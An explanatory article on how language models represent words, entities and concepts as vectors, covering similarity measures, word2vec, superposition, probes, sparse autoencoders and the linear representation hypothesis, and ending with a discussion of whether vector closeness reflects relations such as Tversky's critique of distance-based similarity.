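# Concepts as vectors in language models, and whether moving entities closer or further apart changes their relations

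## What does it mean to place concepts in a vector space?

In a vector space, every item has a position given by a list of numbers. Two numbers give a position on a sheet of paper, and three give a position in a room. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into such lists, transform them, and convert the result into a prediction of the text that comes next. In a large model, each list typically contains thousands of numbers. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the same formulas for length and angle apply, which is why we speak of words, people and places as lying near each other, far apart, or in a certain direction.

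Researchers in information retrieval were placing documents and search terms in vector spaces in the 1960s and 1970s, decades before modern language models. A modern model, however, learns the positions from text and then computes its answers from them, so a researcher can move a vector while the model runs and see whether the answers change.

### One word on its way through a model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's *embedding*, the vector the model stores for the token before it processes any context. Training sets the values in the table, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The word "Jordan" therefore starts with the same embedding in "Michael Jordan" and in "the Kingdom of Jordan".

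The vectors then pass through a series of *layers*, or rounds of computation, and large models have dozens of them. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates the vector at each position in two steps. First, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how one part of attention determines which positions it draws from, and another determines what it writes to the vector. Then a small network processes each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector.

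A token's vector at a given layer, after attention has mixed in information from other tokens, is its *hidden state*. "Jordan" always starts with the same embedding, but attention to "Michael" adds information that fits a basketball player, while attention to "Kingdom" adds information that fits a country, so the two hidden states become different. A word's average hidden state over many sentences also changes from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* finds that average statistics of the training text account for much of that change. A claim that two words are "close" in a language model is therefore incomplete without a layer and a set of contexts.

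To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state at the last position after the final layer and multiplies it with each token's output vector to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. After "Michael Jordan played for the Chicago", the token "Bulls" should get a high score. Changing the final hidden state changes the scores, though possibly by too little to change the top answer.

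### Measuring closeness

The multiplication in that last step is the *dot product*, and most of the other measures build on it. We can illustrate these measures with three vectors of two entries each, a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (−4, 3).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so a · b = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The *length* of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, by Pythagoras' theorem. All three vectors here have length 5. The *distance* between two vectors is the length of their difference. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by both lengths, and equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

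| Pair | Dot product | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| a and c | 0 | 7.07 | 0 |
| b and c | −7 | 8 | −0.28 |

*Proximity* can mean high cosine similarity or small distance, and two vectors can be close by one measure but not the other. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves its cosine similarity with a at 0.96, because its direction doesn't change, but increases the distance between them from 1.41 to 5.39.

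The *projection* of a vector onto a direction is how far the vector extends along that direction. It equals the dot product of the vector with another vector that marks the direction, divided by the length of that second vector. The projection of a is 24/5 = 4.8 onto b's direction and 0 onto c's direction.

Moving a halfway towards b, to (3.5, 3.5), raises its cosine similarity with b from 0.96 to 0.99, as intended. But it also changes a's projection onto c from 0 to −0.7. If c's direction stands for some property, the move has altered that property too, because the step from a to b was not at right angles to c. This toy example has only two dimensions, which leave little room to avoid such side effects. Thousands of dimensions offer more room, but models fill it up, as discussed below.

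### The company a word keeps

The usual explanation for why positions in a vector space relate to meaning starts from the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea in linguistics that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The British linguist J. R. Firth popularised it in the 1950s by remarking that a word is characterised by the company it keeps. For example, someone who has never heard of Ljubljana but reads about its mayor, airport and old town will guess that it is a city.

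In 2013 a group at Google turned this into a fast training method, word2vec. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it. The other, skip-gram, goes the opposite way and uses a word to predict its neighbours within a few positions on either side. Each word w has a vector v_w for its role as the predicting word and a second vector u_w for its role as a neighbour. The model's probability of finding neighbour c near word w is the softmax of their dot products:

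$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

Training adjusts all the vectors to make the neighbours that really occur as probable as possible. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which is expensive, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a cheaper task that they called negative sampling. For each real pair (w, c), the program draws a handful of random words n and maximises

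$$\log \sigma(u_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{n} \log \sigma(-u_n \cdot v_w), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Differentiating the formula shows that a single training step moves v_w towards u_c by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(u_c · v_w), and away from each random u_n by an amount proportional to σ(u_n · v_w). Suppose the text contains "hotels in Paris" and, elsewhere, "hotels in Rome". The vectors for Paris and Rome both move towards the neighbour vector for "hotels". Over a billion words of news, they make many such moves, mostly towards the same neighbour vectors, and end up similar even if the two names never appear in the same sentence.

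The random words are essential because, as Goldberg and Levy (2014) pointed out in *word2vec Explained*, the task has a trivial solution without them. If all the vectors are identical and their dot products are about 40, the model assigns a probability of practically 1 to every pair. Goldberg and Levy also called the explanation in terms of shared contexts "very hand-wavy" and asked for something more formal.

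There is now a good deal that is more formal. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a result that word2vec in effect compresses a table of co-occurrence counts. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together in a window of text, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of finding each at all. The entry in the table is

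$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

which is positive when the two words turn up together more often than chance and negative when they do so less often. With enough dimensions (and ignoring the table's negative eigenvalues) the dot products of the word vectors reproduce the table. With fewer dimensions the vectors keep only its strongest patterns, the ones that many words share. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds a measurement that fits: average co-occurrence is positive for words close together in a taxonomy and falls off rapidly as they get further apart.

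The months of the year show the effect of compression. How often two months occur together depends roughly on the interval between them, and Karkada and colleagues prove that vectors which reflect such a table must lie on a closed loop, with January next to December. They found this loop in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model. At moderate numbers of dimensions, the loop remained even after they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year (one might think of "snow" or "harvest"), which keep the months in position. So a word's position depends on many other words, and removing the sentences that two words share need not separate them.

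Word2vec has one vector per word and no hidden states that depend on the sentence, which makes it a much simpler object than a language model. The match in the months suggests that the simple statistics leave a visible mark on the larger models, without showing that they settle everything. (Word2vec is also the source of the well-known word analogies, such as king − man + woman landing near queen, which Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, likewise derive from co-occurrence.)

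### More directions than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They can do this by using directions that are *nearly* at right angles, because there are vastly more of these.

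A high-dimensional space can hold many nearly perpendicular directions, as a calculation with random vectors shows. If each of a vector's d entries is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip, the cosine similarity of two such vectors is the average of d products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The products mostly cancel, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The chance that it falls outside ±ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs outside ±ε is below one, and some choice of N vectors must have no such pair. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

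In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that neural networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, as a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors. They called this *superposition*. They treated a hidden vector as a sum of features, each a property of the input with its own direction (the next section covers how researchers find such directions). They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this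 carries over to real networks.

Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has cosine −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, as a common network component does, recovers all three features exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the result when no feature is active, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart. Recovering features therefore depends on how many are active at once, even when their directions are well separated. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially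 many features relative to its neurons even if the next layer reads them linearly, which is the simplest way. But the width required for linear reading grows nearly with the square of the number of features active together, according to bounds that Shi and colleagues collect.

Superposition also affects what happens when somebody moves a vector. For N directions in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap: averaged over the directions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others sum to at least (N − d)/d. With 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 11. Moving a hidden state one unit along one direction therefore also shifts the readings along the other 49,999. In the best-spread arrangement, each shift is only about 0.015, but their squares add up to about 11, compared with 1 for the intended change. A network may well filter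 out shifts that small, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it does.

### Entities and relations

An *entity* is a particular thing the model can be asked about, such as a person, a city or a company. An entity doesn't always correspond to a single token. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the meaning of "Boston Globe", a newspaper, is not a natural combination of the meanings of "Boston" and "Globe", so they replaced such names with single units before training. Current language models generally don't do this, so a name often spans several tokens. Attention combines information from these tokens in hidden states, which contain the model's information about the entity.

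A *relation* is a named link from one entity to another. Each relation has a type, and the test questions that Mikolov and colleagues wrote for word2vec include types such as capital and country, currency and country, and city and state. A relation usually has a direction too. Paris is the capital of France, but France is not the capital of Paris. Cosine similarity has no type or direction, because it gives a single number for a pair of vectors, whichever order they are in.

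A language model that correctly names the capital of France does so using only vectors and the weights that transform them. Training places those vectors according to the contexts in which words appear, so their positions may carry some of what the model can report about how two entities are related. Researchers can test this by moving two entities closer together and checking whether the model infers a different relation between them.

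## How is a concept found as a direction or a region?

Moving an entity towards a concept requires a vector for that concept. Language models don't come with labelled concept vectors, so researchers estimate them from examples. They use several methods, which can give quite different vectors for the same concept.

### Pairs and averages

The simplest method uses pairs of words with opposite meanings. Subtracting the embedding of "small" from the embedding of "large" gives a vector that points from small to large. Unfortunately, it also contains everything else that separates the two words ("small talk" is a phrase and "large talk" isn't). Averaging the differences over several pairs, say large/small, big/little and huge/tiny, keeps what the pairs have in common, while the rest partly cancels out. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, write the result as

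$$s = \frac{\sum_i (u_i^{+} - u_i^{-})}{\left\lVert \sum_i (u_i^{+} - u_i^{-}) \right\rVert}$$

where u_i⁺ and u_i⁻ are the vectors of the two words in pair i, and the division sets the length to 1. The words needn't be antonyms. Valois and colleagues use good/bueno and bad/malo to get a direction from Spanish to English.

The method needs only a short list of word pairs and returns one axis. "Mouse" should have a low projection onto the size axis and "elephant" a high one. A later section compares such projections with human ratings. But some concepts have no suitable pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, and adds that the words in one pair can differ in several concepts.

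Whole texts avoid the need for word pairs. A researcher collects n₊ texts that have the concept and n₋ texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and records a hidden state h for each text at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The *difference-of-means* vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in -} h_j$$

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) gets its two sets of texts by running samples with and without an added prefix, and then scales v to length 1. Using the same samples for both sets is sensible because v contains every average difference between the sets. For example, if the toxic texts in a collection are also shorter than the harmless ones, v will point partly towards shortness.

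The two averages also ignore how much the hidden states vary around them. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, corrects for this with a standard statistical formula:

$$d = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, the covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how much each set varies in each direction, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), but within each set the second entry has nine times the variance of the first. The difference of means weights both entries equally. Xiong's formula gives a vector close to the direction (9, 1), because the same difference separates the sets less clearly in an entry that varies more.

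### Probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state h whether a concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes σ(w · h + b), where σ is the same function as in word2vec's training formula. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples. The trained w is then used as the concept's direction, and the probe's accuracy is measured on examples not used in training.

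For a concept with C classes, such as parts of speech, the probe uses one vector per class to compute a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Only the differences between scores matter, so Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, subtract the average class vector from each class vector, which leaves C − 1 independent directions. The linear combinations of these directions form the concept's *subspace*.

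A probe's accuracy depends heavily on what the labels are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a small model that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for telling black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The model evidently stores the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

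A linear probe can only find concepts that it can read by a weighted sum. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a nonlinear predictor instead, and extract a direction from it afterwards. *Science* published the work in February 2026, according to MIT News. The method is called a recursive feature machine, and needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It works as follows, separately for each layer:

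1. Run the prompts through the model and record the last token's hidden state for each, with label 1 if the prompt has the concept and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Fit a predictor f that estimates the label of a new hidden state from its distances to the recorded ones. A recorded state's influence on the new one shrinks in proportion to e^(−r/L), where r is a weighted distance between the two and L sets how fast the influence falls off. If δ is the difference between the two states, then

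$$r = \sqrt{\delta^\top M\,\delta}$$

At the start, M is the identity matrix, which makes r the ordinary distance.

3. At every recorded state, compute the gradient of f, which is the direction in which a small step would change the prediction most. Replace M with the average of the gradients' outer products:

$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. Distances along directions that affect the prediction now count for more.
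5. Take the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall, as the concept vector.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* uses a correlation to choose which sign means "more of the concept". When a concept needs more than one direction, the next eigenvectors of M provide the others.

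### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe for parts of speech can do well by memorising a label for each word, without finding anything about grammar. This works because a word can usually be identified from its hidden state, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. For example, "dog" is nearly always a noun and "the" is always an article.

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* to test how well a probe can score by memorising words. They give each word a random label, so that "dog" might be a 3 wherever it occurs and "the" a 7, and train a second probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can do better than chance only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the real probe's score minus the second probe's score. If the real probe scored 95% and the second 85%, selectivity would be only 10 points.

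High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe is trained on hidden states and labels, without the model's output, so the remaining layers might ignore the direction it finds. Lee and colleagues therefore separate two claims that papers often conflate: that a feature can be read from a hidden state, and that later computation depends on it.

Removal tests address the second claim. If v is a direction of length 1, then

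$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

is the hidden state with its projection onto v removed. In the earlier toy example, removing b's direction from a = (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is at a right angle to b. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) does the same for a whole subspace, by splitting the space into a concept part and the part at right angles to it, and keeping only the latter. As Wang and colleagues describe, Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions, removed them, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If it doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on those directions. If performance drops, the reason may be that the directions overlapped with other features (which is likely under superposition), so it makes sense to compare the drop with what happens after removing random directions.

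Wang and colleagues also studied two models during training, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how much of the prediction error's sensitivity lies in a concept's subspace, again minus a control. For several concepts, the probe's score rose and then leveled off, while the sensitivity peaked and then fell. The probe's score is thus a poor guide to how strongly the prediction error depends on a concept at a given point in training.

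### Directions without labels

The methods so far can only find concepts that somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* takes unlabelled hidden states and tries to undo superposition, by writing each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it computes

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

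The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second penalises using many features at once. The vector z typically has many more entries than h, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Column i of W_d is the direction for feature i, and z_i is the feature's strength.

The autoencoder can be trained on any text, though it needs a great deal of it. It returns thousands or millions of directions without names. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts where it is strongest. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small model, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A concept someone wants may not be in the dictionary, or may have more than one entry. Beaglehole and colleagues consider this difficulty of isolating a specific concept the main problem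 with unsupervised methods, which is why they use labels.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching for a concept's direction assumes that the concept has one. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in their work on superposition. Lee and colleagues count 16 papers that used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

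The strong version of the claim is that all the features a network uses are directions. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and there are several. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because finding features that aren't directions doesn't rule out that others are.

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "is the hypothesis true?" has no answer until someone specifies a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. For a hidden state h(x) at the chosen location, they call the feature y linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

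$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A linear readout predicts the feature with an average error ℓ of at most ε over the dataset D. To show that the model also uses the feature, a researcher must change h and get the matching change in the output.

Results change with each of the four choices. In Othello, the outcome depended on how the experimenters defined the feature. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe word embeddings as an example of the dataset's effect, since they scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a broader one. Location also matters. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for features such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15, but the main mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

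### Which angles mean something?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This difference matters at the last layer, for example, where a token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state h with the token's output vector u. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every u with Au and h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h keeps every dot product, and therefore every probability, the same, but can change the angles between output vectors.

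Suppose the directions for two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have cosine similarity 0.71. The matrix that turns (x, y) into (x − y, y) leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The cosine is now 0, but the model makes exactly the same predictions, so we can't tell from its behaviour which cosine is right.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose a measure of angle on the basis of meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Gender and language are separable: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four places. Being a mammal and being an animal aren't, because nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. Park and colleagues want separable concepts to be at right angles, and they call an inner product (a generalised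 dot product) with this property a *causal inner product*. In practice, they use

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Equivalently, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, one can first "whiten" the output vector γ(y) of each token y,

$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\gamma(y)$$

and then use the ordinary dot product. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

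The advantage of a vector built from word pairs is that researchers can use it to change the model's output. Let u_W be the difference vector for one concept, such as gender, and u_Z the vector for a separable one, such as language. For two tokens that differ by u_W, adding Σ⁻¹u_W to the final hidden state increases the score difference by u_Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ u_W, which is positive. For two tokens that differ by u_Z, it changes the score difference by u_Zᵀ Σ⁻¹ u_W, which is zero by assumption. The score of "queen" therefore rises relative to "king", but the scores of French words don't change relative to their English equivalents. Park and colleagues build both probes and steering vectors from the same pairs, and report experiments with LLaMA-2 that support the scheme.

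Finding that two concepts are at right angles after whitening seems to be weak evidence that they are causally separable. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, as the previous section showed, and Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and colleagues in which whitening made random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. The post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* makes a similar objection. *When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero values as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but two random vectors would pass that test too. It's more convincing to shift one concept and check that the probabilities for the other don't change.

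### Classes as regions

"Large" comes in degrees, so an axis suits it. "Bird" is a class, and things are either in it or out of it (penguins included). Xiong gets from directions to classes by adding a threshold. An object with vector v has attribute m if

$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$$

where τ_m is halfway between the average projections of the objects with and without the attribute. The objects that pass lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a *half-space*. Requiring several attributes at once means taking the intersection of their half-spaces. For instance, flying animals fill one half-space and hunting animals another, and eagles belong where the two overlap. Each additional attribute can only shrink the region, which is how narrower classes come about. Two animals can also have nearly identical vectors and still fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

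Xiong tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using animals, plants, foods, events and cognition terms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. The results were scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that were right with the share of right attributes that the method found. F1 was 78–83% for animals, plants and foods and 70–75% for the two abstract domains, events and cognition, compared with 45–50% for random directions. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled which objects have which attributes, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

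The same projections can be used to infer that one class contains another. Object A counts as a kind of B if A projects strongly onto the attributes that are strong for B. This test reached an F1 of 77% for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. To combine two classes, Xiong takes the smaller of their two projections for each attribute and looks for the words that fit best. Eagle and falcon gave "hawk", "osprey" and "kestrel" among others, which is reasonable. Horse and zebra gave "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which are zebras, so the operation finds something looser than the overlap of two sets.

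Park and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), instead represent classes as polytopes, flat-sided shapes whose corners are the vectors of the members. For example, the polytope for four kinds of animal would be a tetrahedron. They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Their theory predicts that the step from a class to a subclass, such as v_mammal − v_animal, is at a right angle to the class vector, v_animal, and they found cosines close to zero between these vectors.

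Lee and colleagues are sceptical of the random comparison that made this result look special. The test is whether (v_mammal − v_animal) · v_animal is about zero, and the comparison replaces v_animal with a random vector r. Since v_mammal · r is about zero in high dimensions, (v_mammal − r) · r is about −‖r‖², which can't be zero. The random comparison therefore fails the test for a reason unrelated to hierarchies.

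Park and colleagues studied only the output vectors of single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from intermediate layers and included names of more than one token. Using prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they fitted a linear map from the hidden state of the child (Osaka) to that of its parent (Japan). They then inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the children's hidden states. To classify a new child, they picked the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

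In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct parent ranked first for 68% of places and 93% of organisations. The information occupied a subspace of roughly 150–250 dimensions, out of several thousand. Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information, by subtracting one parent's direction, adding another's, and checking whether the model now preferred the new parent. This worked for 67% of places and 57% of organisations. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, they could read the parent in 80% of cases but change it in only 12%. A vector can therefore identify parents fairly well but be nearly useless for changing them. The same was true of a simpler method, averaging the hidden states of a parent's known children, which identified 47% of the parents for people in Llama 3.1 8B but changed only 10%.

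### Months on a circle

Some features don't fit on a single axis. Engels and colleagues found that days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues count this finding as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. The circle of months is also consistent with the loop that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics.

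Suppose January is at (1, 0) and the other months follow in 30-degree steps around a circle of radius 1. On the horizontal axis, February and December both have projection 0.87, and April and October both have 0. Any other axis has the same problem, so identifying the month takes two directions.

Moving a month is harder still, because "one month later" is a rotation by 30 degrees, and no single added vector can reproduce that for all twelve months. For example, the shift from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closer to June, at (−0.87, 0.5), than to August, at (−0.87, −0.5).

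Rotations may be useful beyond calendars. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) treats changes to whole sentences, such as negation, as rotations on a sphere. Across seven languages and three sentence-encoding models, the predicted vectors for negated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the actual vectors. The result may not hold for a chatbot's hidden states, because these models were specialised for encoding sentences.

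### Names that span several tokens

All of these methods need one vector per entity, but most names have several tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that 87% of the names in a standard collection of news text split into two or more tokens, with a median of three.

Researchers usually represent a named entity by the hidden state of the last token in its name. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Eiffel Tower" the hidden states for "Eiffel" can't draw on "Tower", whereas the last token's can draw on the whole name. Morand and colleagues tested how much of the name this vector holds by giving it to a model with a prompt trained to elicit the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. For random three-token sequences, the figure was only 9%, which suggests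 that models treat names as units. When the model also had access to the original text, it reached 93%. The last token therefore often doesn't store the full name, presumably because the model can use attention to retrieve the rest from the text.

An alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens, but this loses their order. Valois and colleagues point out that in one vocabulary "ad" and "mit" make "admit", while "mit" and "ad" make "mitad", Spanish for "half", so both words have the same average. They instead keep the token vectors as an ordered sequence, which they call a frame, and compare words position by position. Morand and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model turned the averaged embeddings of "ITALY" back into "YALIT". Even so, averaging improved the reproduction of names, from 33% to 51% for embeddings, and it also helped with hidden states.

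Averaging an entity's tokens gave a better vector for recovering its name but a worse one for finding what it is related to. Morand and colleagues fitted a linear map from landmarks to their countries on 50 examples. With last-token hidden states, the map gave the right country for 74% of the test landmarks. Averaging the tokens lowered this accuracy, as did an extra layer trained to clean up the vectors for reproducing names.

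## Does closeness between two entities show how they are related?

The closeness of two entities' vectors is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Word2vec's training gives two words similar vectors when they share neighbours in text, and words can share neighbours for different reasons. "Car" and "bus" name the same type of thing. "Car" and "driving" name different types of thing but belong to the same topic. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, and both often come before "water" and "weather". We'd expect a high cosine similarity for all three pairs, so a high similarity doesn't show which relation two words have.

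Word frequency also affects the vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, note that word2vec picks its random words with a probability proportional to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. Training therefore pushes vectors away from common words more often than from rare ones.

Opposites also lie close together in current language models. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) built vectors for nine degrees of importance, from "trivial" to "momentous", in gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. At layer 10, the cosine averaged 0.90 across all pairs, though the two extremes may be further apart. Part of this closeness probably comes from the method, a difference of means that subtracts the same neutral texts from all nine concepts. Still, a cosine of 0.90 here does not mean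 that the concepts have roughly the same meaning.

### One number for many relations

Even a perfect measure of closeness would not show a relation's type or direction. Paris is the capital of France, its largest city, and a place within it, but the cosine between their two vectors is the same for all three relations.

Distances must also obey the *triangle inequality*: the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Relations have no such rule. For example, Portugal borders Spain and Spain borders France, but Portugal doesn't border France. This example alone doesn't conflict with the triangle inequality, because if "borders" meant "at most 1 apart", Portugal and France could still be up to 2 apart.

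When closeness is measured by cosine, the triangle inequality applies to the angles between vectors. If A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and so do B and C, each angle is about 26 degrees. A and C are then at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.62. But if the two cosines are 0.7, the cosine of A and C is only guaranteed to be at least −0.02. That hardly restricts it, because even unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions have cosines near 0.

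Storing a relation as closeness is harder when an entity has many partners. The squared cosines between one vector and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If a hundred people have nothing in common except the country they live in, and their vectors are perpendicular to one another and equally close to the country's vector, each can have a cosine of at most 0.1 with it. A model that stored "lives in" purely as closeness would have to make these people's vectors similar to one another or keep them all barely close to the country's vector.

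Comparing pairs of words doesn't avoid these constraints. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* describes an experiment with the pairs nurse/patient, mother/baby and frog/tadpole. Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but nurse is not to patient as frog is to tadpole. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports that people's judgments of how similar two relations are violate both symmetry and the triangle inequality, and that word2vec can't account for this. (A later section covers models that treat a relation as an offset or a matrix.)

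### Tversky's case against distance

Psychologists were arguing about this long before there were language models. Most theories of similarity in the 1970s placed objects at points in a space, with less similar objects further apart. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, pointed out that a distance δ must satisfy three conditions, and argued that human judgments don't fit them well:

$$\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0, \qquad \delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a), \qquad \delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c)$$

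The first condition, minimality, implies that everything is equally similar to itself. But people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as "the same" more reliably than others.

Tversky's strongest evidence was against symmetry. When he asked 69 people to choose between "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea", 66 preferred the first. People also say that an ellipse is like a circle rather than that a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky thought we compare the less prominent thing to the more prominent one.

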